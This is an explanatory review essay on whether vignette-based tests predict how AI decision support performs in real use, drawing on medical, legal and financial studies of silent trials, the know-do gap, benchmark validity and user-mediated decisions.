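# Do Test Cases Predict How AI Decision Support Performs in Use? Evidence from Medicine, Law and Finance

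## What a vignette test measures, and what it is meant to predict

AI decision support is software that advises a person who has to make a decision about a case. The advice may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a draft legal argument or a recommendation to buy. The person may be a doctor, patient, judge, lawyer, lender or investor, and still makes the decision and can ignore the advice.

Researchers mostly test AI decision support systems on vignettes. A vignette is a written case with an agreed correct answer, made to test a person or an AI system. Vignette tests cost little and endanger nobody, and anyone can repeat them. But a hospital or bank wants to know how good decisions will be when its own staff or customers use the system on live cases, and a vignette score does not measure that directly.

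Legal definitions of decision support tend to be narrower. In the United States, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal category of medical devices in 2016. The FDA, which regulates such devices, issued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) as guidance on which software is excluded. According to a law firm's summary, Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Another firm, Covington, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance does not address tools for patients and consumers. A definition limited to the software it does address would exclude chatbots that people consult at home, as well as all decision support in courts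 and banks.

### From the written case to live use

Vignettes are older than AI, and medical researchers have long used them to study doctors. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud, 2015) describes them as short, clear texts that let every physician assess the same scenario.

A vignette might describe an invented patient, a 46-year-old woman who was carrying boxes upstairs when she developed a severe headache that peaked within seconds. She has vomited once, her neck is stiff, she has no history of migraine and her temperature is normal. A test's answer key consists of the answers that count as correct and the rule for matching responses to them. For this vignette, the correct answers are "subarachnoid haemorrhage", a bleed around the brain, and "go to an emergency department now".

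Almost every detail in that paragraph helps with the diagnosis. The speed of onset matters most. According to *Other primary headaches*, an overview of less common headache types, a "thunderclap" headache is defined by pain that rises from nothing to its maximum within seconds to minutes, and severity does not help the diagnosis. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* sets out the Ottawa rule, a checklist for deciding which headache patients need investigation for a bleed, and her age, the exertion and the stiff neck are all on it. Whoever wrote the vignette has already taken the patient's history, so the system only has to recognise the pattern.

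A record study is a retrospective test on real past cases, such as hospital notes, court files or loan applications. A busy doctor's note about the same woman might read "46, headache since this morning, pain 8 out of 10, nausea, no fever, takes a blood pressure tablet, paracetamol did not help." The note adds a drug history and a failed painkiller, which have little bearing on the diagnosis, and omits how quickly the headache came on. The omission is realistic. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* (Rimmele, Janke and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the notes on 1,020 patients who had come to a German university hospital with headache as their main complaint, and none of the notes recorded whether the headache had a thunderclap onset. The doctors may well have asked and not written down the answer, as the paper acknowledges, but a system that has only the notes would still lack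 it. Hospitals also differ in this. In Singapore, *Headache in the Emergency Department* found sudden or thunderclap onset in the records of 36 out of 579 headache patients.

Records can also reveal too much. If the note mentions that the doctor ordered an urgent brain scan, a system can infer what the doctor suspected and repeat it.

In a conversation, facts come out only when somebody raises them. The woman types that she has had a horrible headache since this morning and feels sick, and asks whether it could be stress. She doesn't mention the boxes, how quickly the pain peaked, or her neck. A good question could bring out each of these details, whereas the hospital note can't be questioned. To test a system on such exchanges, an evaluator can hire an actor or use a simulated user, an AI model that plays the patient or client. Both work from a script, so an actor who has learned that the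 pain peaked within seconds will report it correctly when asked, while a frightened patient may not remember.

Real people's messages are less complete than test vignettes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the British public medical scenarios to work through with a chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

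Silent running means running a system on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. It is also called a silent trial or shadow evaluation, among other names (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). The system would receive the woman's data as soon as the hospital produced them, in whatever state they were, and its answer would be saved for later comparison.

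*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows the value of this step. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On past images that the team had held back from training, it reached an AUC of 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On the first live cases, the AUC fell to 0.50. The new patients were younger, and the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. Most of the drop came from a change in image format from JPEG to PNG, a kind of fault that no written case would have exposed. When the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC on the same patients rose to 0.85.

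*High Time for Pathology AI* notes, however, that silent running cannot directly establish any change in workload or reporting time, because the clinicians never see the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations from the decade to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established, although silent trials allow this.

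The last type is the deployment study, which prospectively follows a system while real people use it on live cases. In a before-and-after design, the evaluator compares results from the months before the system arrived with results from the months after, so anything else that changed in between, such as new staff or a second scanner, can also affect the comparison. In a randomized design, the evaluator randomly assigns which patients, doctors or branches get the system. In either design, the result for the woman with the headache depends partly on whether the nurse at the desk saw the alert, believed it and sent her for a scan.

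Of 1,357 AI medical devices with US authorization, researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness, according to a count by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto, reported in HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). The *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation* (2022) recommends small live studies before large trials, partly to catch safety problems while few patients are exposed.

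### When real people act out a written case

The experiment by Bean and colleagues was a vignette study, although its 1,298 participants, random assignment and real conversations with commercial chatbots make it look like a deployment study. Each participant read a scenario in the second person ("You have a persistent headache…"), pretended to be the patient, and chose a course of action that the researchers compared with an answer three doctors had agreed on. The researchers call the scenarios clinical vignettes and say that the design left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Participants also had the relevant facts already organized on a screen, whereas a patient has to notice them first.

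It is hard to say how much the missing stress matters, but there is some evidence from doctors. Rousseau and colleagues turned the files of women with severe bleeding after childbirth into vignettes and gave 30 obstetricians four each. Without the obstetricians being told, two came from their own past cases and two from colleagues' cases. The final treatment they chose on paper matched the one actually given in 82% of their own cases but only 48% of their colleagues' cases, so the vignettes captured something about how each doctor practises. Yet in five cases, an obstetrician who had removed the womb immediately in reality delayed the operation on paper. Rousseau and colleagues think that a text cannot fully convey the urgency, and that respondents may lean towards what guidelines recommend to look good.

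Predicting practice from vignette answers takes more steps when the answers come from an AI decision support system. The 82% figure comes from comparing obstetricians' answers with what they had done one or two years earlier. When a model answers a vignette, the hospital wants to predict what someone else will do after reading the model's advice.

### External validity

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds for other people, tasks, outcomes and settings. It always depends on the target to which the result is applied. The same vignette score may predict a system's performance well on a licensing exam and poorly at a night-time emergency desk, so calling a test "valid" means little until the evaluator names the use. Methodologists distinguish four dimensions along which a study and its target can differ.

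The people may differ. In the silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, the infants were on average 35 weeks old, against 61 weeks in the training data. The treatment, meaning whatever the study gives its participants, may also differ. A legal research tool tested with the complete case file is in effect a different treatment when a lawyer uploads three documents and a hurried question. The outcome may differ too. A test of a credit model might measure agreement with past loan officers, while the bank cares about repayment. Finally, the context may differ. A risk score that helps judges in a county with supervised release may be useless in a county where the only choices are jail and unconditional release.

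People and contexts are easy to confuse, but the difference affects what an evaluator can conclude from a study. If the study included both young and old patients, the evaluator can reweight its results for an older population. But if every patient came from a hospital with a scanner on site, reweighting cannot show how the results would differ in clinics without one.

### The gap

Let $R_V$ be performance on vignettes and $R_D$ performance in deployment, with higher numbers better. The gap is

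$$R_D - R_V$$

and it is negative when a system does worse in use than on paper. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write the same difference with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, in place of the vignettes, and go on to split it into parts.

The gap can be negative or positive, though most discussion assumes it is negative. The hospital note that left out the speed of onset shows how it can be negative. It can be positive because a doctor can feel the patient's neck, ask another question or reject a silly suggestion. Case mix, the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases, can move the gap in either direction even if the system stays the same. For example, a system that is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones would score 77.5% on a vignette set where half the cases are hard.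 In a clinic where one case in ten is hard, it would score 91.5%, a gap of plus 14 points. If the two mixes were swapped, the gap would be minus 14 points.

Headache shows how far a test's mix of cases can differ from the mix in practice. One of the ten scenarios that Bean and colleagues used was based on subarachnoid haemorrhage. *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule* puts the rate of this condition at about 0.7 to 2% among people who come to an emergency department with acute headache. A system that told everyone with a headache to call an ambulance would get the vignette right every time. The Ottawa rule misses very few bleeds, but *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* calculates that strict use would send 76% of patients without a bleed for further tests. That comes to 722 unnecessary investigations for every 1,000 patients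 if 5% have a bleed, the average rate in the studies it pooled. A test made up only of true bleeds would not count any of these investigations.

A deeper difficulty is that $R_D$ and $R_V$ often measure different things. When Bean and colleagues gave their scenarios directly to three models from 2024, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5%. Raman and colleagues treat the second figure as deployment performance and so arrive at a gap of about 60 points. Both figures, however, come from the same ten vignettes. The gap is large and important, but it is between a model working alone and a person using one, rather than between vignettes and deployment. To measure the gap between vignettes and deployment, an evaluator would have to measure the same quantity in both settings, as Kwong's team did when they tested the model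 alone both times.

A health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot also needs to know what people would do without it, which neither figure measures. In Bean's experiment, the control group mostly used search engines and health websites, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

### Process and outcome measures

Evaluators also have to choose what $R$ measures. A process measure records how well somebody made or documented a decision, such as whether the doctor asked about onset, whether the scan took place within the hour, or whether a bail memo cited the right cases. An outcome measure records what happened afterwards to the person or the money, such as survival, rearrest, default or return. Outcomes take longer to observe, and some can never be observed. For example, a lender sees defaults only on the loans it granted (the problem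 of selective labels).

An invented patient has no real outcome, so a vignette can yield only process measures. These can still be useful. *AI as an intervention* accepts "proximal" outcomes, early results that correlate with the one that matters to the patient, as a way to learn about a model before a trial. But that correlation needs its own evidence, and process and outcome measures are sometimes hard to separate. In the kidney study, the "true" answer was whether the child eventually had surgery, which depends partly on the kidney and partly on the surgeons' decision.

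How much the vignette about the woman with the headache can predict depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Does the written case contain what a real one contains? Would the system give the same answer in free text as it does when choosing from four options? What do people tell the system, and what do they do with its reply? Do hospitals, courts and banks act on better advice, and are patients, defendants and borrowers better off when they do? Does an earlier result still hold once the model, the patients or the market have changed?

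## The case for vignettes

Defenders of vignettes start from the problem that doctors see different patients and loan officers read different applications. If the doctors at one clinic diagnose patients correctly more often than those at another, they may be better doctors or they may have had easier patients. When everyone answers the same written cases, the difficulty of the cases can't explain why some people do better than others.

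Peabody, DeMaria and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries*, used a common set of five cases to test 3,584 doctors in countries from Albania to Tajikistan. In one case, a mother brings in a 12-day-old boy who is feeding poorly and won't sleep. The doctors wrote down what they would ask, examine, order, diagnose and prescribe, and the researchers scored the answers mainly against World Health Organization guidelines. The researchers could then compare a doctor in Armenia directly with one in Kazakhstan, without adjusting for the patients each normally sees. They adapted the cases to local equipment, however. For example, doctors in Kazakhstan could not order a chest CT scan because the scans are scarce there.

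### What the evaluator controls

The writer of a vignette decides the patient's diagnosis, so the answer key does not depend on medical records. A study that uses real records usually has to take its answers from them. According to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), a university press release, a team led by the physician John Peabody found that medical records were inaccurate about the diagnosis 43% of the time and correctly noted a second condition in only 27% of cases. An AI system tested against such records can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

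Vignettes also cover events that are too rare to wait for. Severe bleeding follows only 1 to 2% of deliveries. To get two real cases from each obstetrician, Rousseau and colleagues had to search two years of birth registers at seven French maternity units. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* (Aung, Montagu and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar problem with malaria in Myanmar. The researchers watched 20 practitioners each examine a real child with fever and, a few days later, a life-size doll whose "mother" was an actor with a script. Only three of the real children were diagnosed with malaria, too few to show how well the group treated it. With the doll, the researchers could test treatment by all 20 practitioners because they had marked the result on the malaria test kit beforehand. Similarly, a small clinic could run an AI system silently for months without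 seeing a single subarachnoid haemorrhage.

Real cases differ in many ways at once, whereas the writer of a vignette can change one detail and see whether the decision changes. Payton and Gould (2022), in *Vignette Research Methodology*, describe how Californian intensive care units for newborns used this method to study their heavy use of antibiotics. In two versions of a case, 97% and 89% of prescribers chose to stop antibiotics at about 48 hours, once the baby's blood cultures were negative. In another version, the baby's breathing problems took 72 hours to clear up, and only 48% chose to stop. Ordinary discussion could miss such disagreements. One unit thought its prescribers had reached a consensus until their vignette answers showed where they still differed. A lender could test a credit model in the same way by changing only the postcode on an application, since an archive of real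 applications is unlikely to contain two that differ only in postcode.

Vignettes also cost less than actors, who need training and travel and cannot simulate some signs of illness, such as fever. Peabody's team thought an hour of vignettes twice a year would be enough to monitor a doctor, and the 2017 paper reports that one vignette programme cost $2.25 per person served. Evaluators can also use vignettes to set traps for a system that would be unethical to set with a real patient or client. Malhotra and Wig (2004), in *Standardized "Malhotra-Wig Vignettes" for Research in India*, add that vignettes avoid the effect an observer has on the people being watched, but they name external validity as a particular difficulty.

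### Comparing written answers with practice

Vignettes don't help much if people do not do what they write. Peabody and colleagues tested this in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). They randomly chose 20 doctors at two US medical centres for veterans and sent trained actors to their clinics unannounced, using eight cases that covered four common conditions. After each visit, the actor reported what the doctor had done. The researchers also scored the doctor's notes on the visit and the doctor's answers to vignettes that matched the actors' cases exactly. Each score was the percentage of required steps the doctor had completed, judged by the same criteria. The average was 76.2% with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to the notes.

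*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites, two of them private. Doctors scored 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% when graded from their notes, and the vignettes did better than the notes at every site and every level of training. In both studies, doctors did slightly more in the clinic than they wrote on paper, a gap of about 5 points. Peabody has an interest in the method because the format is proprietary and his firm, QURE Healthcare, scored the vignettes in the six-country study. But his two validation studies used a demanding comparison that few tests of AI systems match.

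Both studies mainly compared averages, but two measures can have similar averages and still rank individuals differently. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared individual providers' scores. In seven Chinese provincial capitals, actors made 720 unannounced visits to primary care providers, and at least a week later the researchers gave the same providers the same case on a computer. They could match only 146 pairs of scores. The agreement coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. A hospital buying an AI system has to choose among several, so it needs individual scores, as well as averages, to predict performance in use.

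Evidence from outside medicine is encouraging. Until 2003, voters in many Swiss municipalities decided which immigrants could become citizens. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared those votes with a later survey about hypothetical applicants. They estimated how much each attribute, such as country of origin, raised or lowered support. When respondents judged two applicants side by side, the survey estimates were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes, on average. Other survey designs matched the votes less closely.

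This case favours vignettes because the Swiss voters had also decided from written descriptions of the applicants. Still, Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack. Vignettes may match behaviour less well elsewhere. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* points to a theory that stated intentions predict behaviour less well when people face a high personal risk or have little control over what happens. Both problems may arise when treating a sick child in a crowded clinic, whereas marking a ballot paper involves little of either.

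### The know-do gap

Researchers in low- and middle-income countries have repeatedly found that clinicians do less with patients than they say they would when given a test case. They call this the know-do gap. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, measured it among 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no medical degree. Interviewers gave each practitioner one case of childhood diarrhoea and one of pneumonia, and answered any questions from a script. Each practitioner also received an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a sick two-year-old who was at home. The correct treatment for diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, with or without zinc, and no unnecessary or harmful drugs.

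| What the practitioner did | On the vignette | With the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: offered rehydration salts, alone or with other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Diarrhoea: gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Diarrhoea: gave fully correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |
| Pneumonia: gave drugs, but no antibiotic | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Pneumonia: gave no treatment | 4.7% | 21.0% |

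The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as correct treatment. If any use of rehydration salts counts, practitioners did 55 percentage points worse with the actor than in the vignettes. If only fully correct treatment counts, the difference is 3.5 points, because most of those who offered the salts in the vignettes also added antibiotics. Strictly marked vignettes would therefore have correctly predicted that almost no child would get the right treatment.

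Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small, which is true among practitioners who prescribed something. But about a fifth gave nothing to the actor playing the child's father. When they are counted, the share who gave no antibiotic rises from 16.5% in the vignettes to 35.8% in practice. Some who gave nothing may have been careful rather than negligent, since about a third of practitioners asked the father to bring the child in.

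Other studies report similar differences. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* summarizes work in which providers saw an actor with classic tuberculosis symptoms and some weeks later received the same case as a vignette. The share who ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test was higher in the vignette by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. The vignette was also an easier setting, since interviewers told providers that the patient would answer any question and comply with any instruction (*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*). In Ethiopia, *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* found that 76.0% of health workers knew that cough or fast breathing was a sign of pneumonia, but only 47.3% asked about cough or difficulty breathing when they saw a child.

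Some of the earliest work on the gap between what doctors know and what they do came from India and Tanzania. *The Quality of Medical Advice in Low-Income Countries* (Das, Hammer and Leonard, 2008) reviews evidence from vignettes and direct observation in India, Tanzania, Indonesia and Paraguay. In *Money for nothing*, Das and Hammer (2005) tested doctors in Delhi on vignettes and watched the same doctors at work a month later. The doctors did less than they knew how to do, and incentives affected the size of the shortfall. Private doctors, who earned a fee for each service, came closer to their own vignette performance than public doctors on fixed salaries did to theirs.

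### Competence as a ceiling

Defenders reply that a vignette measures competence, meaning what a clinician is able to do, and that competence limits practice. Aung and colleagues hold a version of this view, regarding vignettes as a valid measure of knowledge but a much weaker measure of the care patients get. Das and Hammer's results also fit it, because the doctors who knew more did more. On this view, even a large gap between competence and practice is informative, since it suggests that the problem lies somewhere other than training. In Bihar, after adjusting for knowledge and workload, Mohanan and colleagues found that practitioners in public facilities asked the actors 16 percentage points fewer of the essential questions about diarrhoea than private practitioners did, and 25 points fewer about pneumonia.

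Peabody's doctors, though, did about 5 points better with actors than on paper, so a vignette score cannot be a strict ceiling on what a doctor can do. Perhaps doctors do some things out of habit that they don't think to write down. It is safer to treat the score as an estimate of competence that can be too low as well as too high.

Part of the defenders' reply is stronger for an AI system. In Bihar, visits for diarrhoea averaged 1.6 minutes, and more than half of the practitioners without a medical qualification sold drugs as part of their work. A model does not get tired or earn money from extra prescriptions. If fatigue and money explained the whole know-do gap, a model's vignette score should predict its performance in practice better than a doctor's score predicts the doctor's.

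However, the person who acts on the model's advice may be tired or have a financial motive. Advice from a model to give rehydration salts would have repeated what most of the Bihar practitioners had already said on paper. It might have been a useful reminder, but it would not have changed what they earned or how many patients were waiting.

A model's output also depends on the information people enter. Only 2.2% of the practitioners asked the actor about the child's urination, which helps to show whether a child is dehydrated. A model relying on these practitioners would usually have lacked that information unless it prompted them for it. Models can also fail for reasons unlike a doctor's fatigue or motives, as the kidney model did when the image format changed.

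Peabody's validation does not automatically transfer to AI. Doctors who answer written cases well have usually examined many patients too, so they tend to have both skills. A model could be excellent at written cases but poor at getting the facts from a frightened patient. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists recent studies in which models matched or outperformed clinicians. It notes that most of these studies relied on simulated vignettes and structured case narratives, and that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

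The ceiling argument works best for ruling systems out. If a model misses a subarachnoid haemorrhage when the vignette lists every sign, it is unlikely to catch one from a message that mentions only a horrible headache and nausea.

### Whether rankings carry over

A hospital choosing between two systems may only need to know which will do better in use, not exactly how well each will do. If all systems perform worse in use than on vignettes by about the same amount, the ranking from vignettes will still be right.

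A comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 offers some support for vignettes. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the researchers tested two specialized clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, by the oncologist Ido Wolf, describes three stages: 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 tasks that tested agreement with physicians' judgment, and 100 questions clinicians had asked during routine work.

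The general models led at every stage. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and GPT 94.2%. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports lower scores for OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). In the second stage, which used open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. On the real questions, physicians rated the general models' answers higher for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

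The exam correctly predicted which group of systems would do better on real questions, even though the specialized tools were built for clinicians. It was less accurate in ranking individual systems and predicting the size of the gaps between them. Gemini led GPT on the exam but trailed it by almost 9 points in the conversations. The gap between the best general model and the better specialized tool grew from about 8 points to 25, so a hospital that had dismissed the exam difference as too small to matter would have been misled.

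UpToDate objected that the sample was limited and could not be reproduced, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard, as Spichak (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. UpToDate has an obvious commercial interest, but its point about reproducing the sample has some force, because the researchers published their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. The real questions also tested only part of live use, because physicians rated the answers, and their ratings do not show whether a clinician would have acted on an answer or whether a patient would have benefited.

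Rankings can also reverse when the candidates work under different conditions. In Delhi, Das and Hammer found that underqualified private doctors knew less than better-qualified public doctors, yet on average gave better care. Similarly, a model with a lower vignette score might do better in use if the hospital connects it to the full patient record, while staff have to type a summary into the other model.

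## Three objections to relying on vignettes

Critics of vignettes disagree about what is wrong with them. Some say vignettes make AI systems look better than they are, because whoever wrote the case has already gathered and sorted the facts. Others say a score depends so much on how the evaluator builds the test that it can be too low as well as too high. Still others say no written test can show that a system helps, since that depends on what people do after reading its advice. These objections call for different remedies, and evidence for one can count against another.

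### The facts are already gathered

Some vignettes for testing health chatbots are written in the first person, as if a patient were typing. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that one such set nonetheless gives exact symptom durations, the number of times the patient used an inhaler and, in half the cases, vital signs and laboratory values. In their view, whoever wrote the prompt has already done the "cognitive work" of triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care.

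In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues compared exam vignettes with hospital notes. They took questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from US medical licensing questions, and matched each one to ten real notes in which the doctor's plan involved the same drug or diagnosis. All seven models in their results did worse on the notes. GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28% and Llama 3 from 54% to 48%, so Llama 3 did better than GPT-4 on the notes despite doing worse on the exam. A correct exam answer barely helped to predict GPT-4's performance on the matching notes, where it scored 29%, compared with 28% overall. Correct answers were somewhat more informative for the other models, whose accuracy was 3 to 14 points higher on the matching notes.

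The notes contained many more medical concepts than the vignettes, and Alaa and colleagues suggest that these concepts, often irrelevant to the decision, distracted the models. But the exam questions, unlike the notes, listed possible answers, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes. The experiment can't separate these causes, and the models are now several generations old.

Other evidence suggests that models do worse when facts arrive gradually. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on vignettes to 62.7% when the model had to converse with the patient. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues that took 21 models through 29 vignettes in stages. The models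 were best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on, and they tended to settle on one too soon. A vignette that supplies every fact at once therefore tests what models do best. However, Rao and colleagues found this weakness using vignettes, so part of the problem is how people usually write them.

### The score depends on how the test is built

In work prompted by a dispute over ChatGPT Health, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format used with a vignette can make a model look worse as well as better. They gave five models the same asthma case and asked for either a single letter or an answer in free text. Three of the models chose the letter for emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts, yet recommended emergency care every time in free text. The effect was reversed on a different set of cases, rewritten in patients' language, where six models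 averaged 84.4% when they had to pick a letter and 78.7% when they answered freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call the instructions given with a case "behaviorally active", meaning that they change the result the test is supposed to measure.

They also doubt that a more realistic message would always make a case harder. Patients leave things out, confuse symptoms and stress irrelevant worries, but a model can ask them questions, which most written tests don't allow.

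If vignettes can understate performance as well as overstate it, a cautious hospital cannot treat the score as an upper limit and has no safe amount to subtract from it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models in a conversation where the evaluator has written the patient's replies in advance, so the model can ask questions before giving advice. They consider this the most important experiment missing from their field, but it would still be a test built from text.

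### Benefit depends on what people do next

Raman and colleagues think better tests would solve only part of the problem, because they see human behaviour as "something that even well-designed benchmarks cannot directly observe". One of their examples is Abaluck and colleagues' study of health workers who used a language model. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but became no better at choosing which patients to test.

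To say which problems a better benchmark could fix, Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions behind a test into two kinds. Task assumptions are about whether the exchanges in the test resemble those in use. For example, a test may assume that patients describe their symptoms as doctors would, or that they put everything in one message. An evaluator can check such assumptions by collecting real conversations. If $P_B$ is the distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark and $P_D$ is the distribution in deployment, the evaluator tests the hypothesis

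$$H_0: P_B = P_D$$

Outcome assumptions concern whether what a test measures tracks what the evaluator cares about. Evaluators may assume that users will adopt a correct answer, or that patients do better when clinicians like the advice. They cannot settle either question from conversations alone.

Raman and colleagues then write the gap as a sum,

$$R_D - R_V \approx \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

where $\Gamma_a$ is the change in performance when assumption $a$ no longer holds. They applied this to the gap of about 60 points that they found in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. Success in naming a relevant condition fell from 95% when the models received the doctors' text to 83% when they received a single message written by a participant, 64% over a conversation of several messages and 34% for the participants themselves. Raman and colleagues attribute the first two drops, 31 points in all, to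 task assumptions and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions. They conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half the gap, although they warn that the figures come from one experiment and that the size of each step depends on the order in which the evaluator drops the assumptions.

### Can a benchmark capture users' mistakes?

The last 30 points reflect decision mediation, Raman and colleagues' term for the step in which the user, rather than the model, makes the final decision. They class it as an outcome assumption, but Bean and colleagues measured it in a vignette study without real patients. A vignette test with human participants can therefore show whether people pass on correct advice.

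*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is a larger test of this kind, built from 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Online workers discussed each question with a chatbot, then chose an answer and earned ten cents if it was correct. Users working with GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. The difference between the two models' scores shrank from 25 points without users to 9 or 5 points with them, depending on whether users had first tried the question themselves.

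The conversations also show where the errors arose. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own, but that users got wrong after talking to it. The model had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of these users had not ignored good advice. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something important. In Raman and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a failure of task assumptions.

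Replacing the people with simulated users would make such tests much cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations and compared its accuracy on new questions with that of real users. The correlation was 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.65 with Llama, up from about 0.4 without the training. The untrained version did not make human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. With Llama, even the trained version predicted real users' accuracy little better than having the model answer the question alone in free text, which gave a correlation of 0.61.

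*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people.

Raman and colleagues are right that a benchmark without people can't be trusted to show whether users will pass on advice. But their category of outcome assumptions includes both what people do and what happens as a result, which need different evidence. Experiments with written cases can measure what people do, at least when people have little at stake, but not whether a patient recovers or a borrower repays. Raman and colleagues partly accept this, since they propose a behavioural experiment to test decision mediation and admit that their two categories form a spectrum.

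### What health benchmarks contain

How much better tests could achieve depends partly on what current ones leave out. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks. All of them work at Apple. They used a language model for most of the labelling, and two physicians who checked a sample of 80 queries found 97% of the labels reasonable. The mix of queries differed greatly from the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office:

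| Reason | Share of benchmark queries | Share of US office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New or acute symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 5.2% of queries included laboratory results, and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record. Queries about self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7%, and most of them came from forum posts rather than chatbot conversations. People over 65 appeared in 4.6% of queries and children in 6.4%.

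Of the queries, 91.9% consisted of a single message, so the model could not ask anything before answering. This supports the objection that tests skip gathering facts. The finding that 72.7% were low-risk is weaker evidence, because 3,271 of the queries came from artificial sleep and fitness cases that the researchers labelled low-risk by rule. Without those, the share would be about 67%.

Office visits are only a rough guide to what people ask a chatbot. Rajkomar and colleagues also say that they found gaps in the evidence and did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics. A neglected topic could be easy for models.

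Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used benchmarks based on medical exams and 40% used hospital data. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked 53 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and reported a "profound disconnect from clinical practice" and a risk that models had seen the test questions during training.

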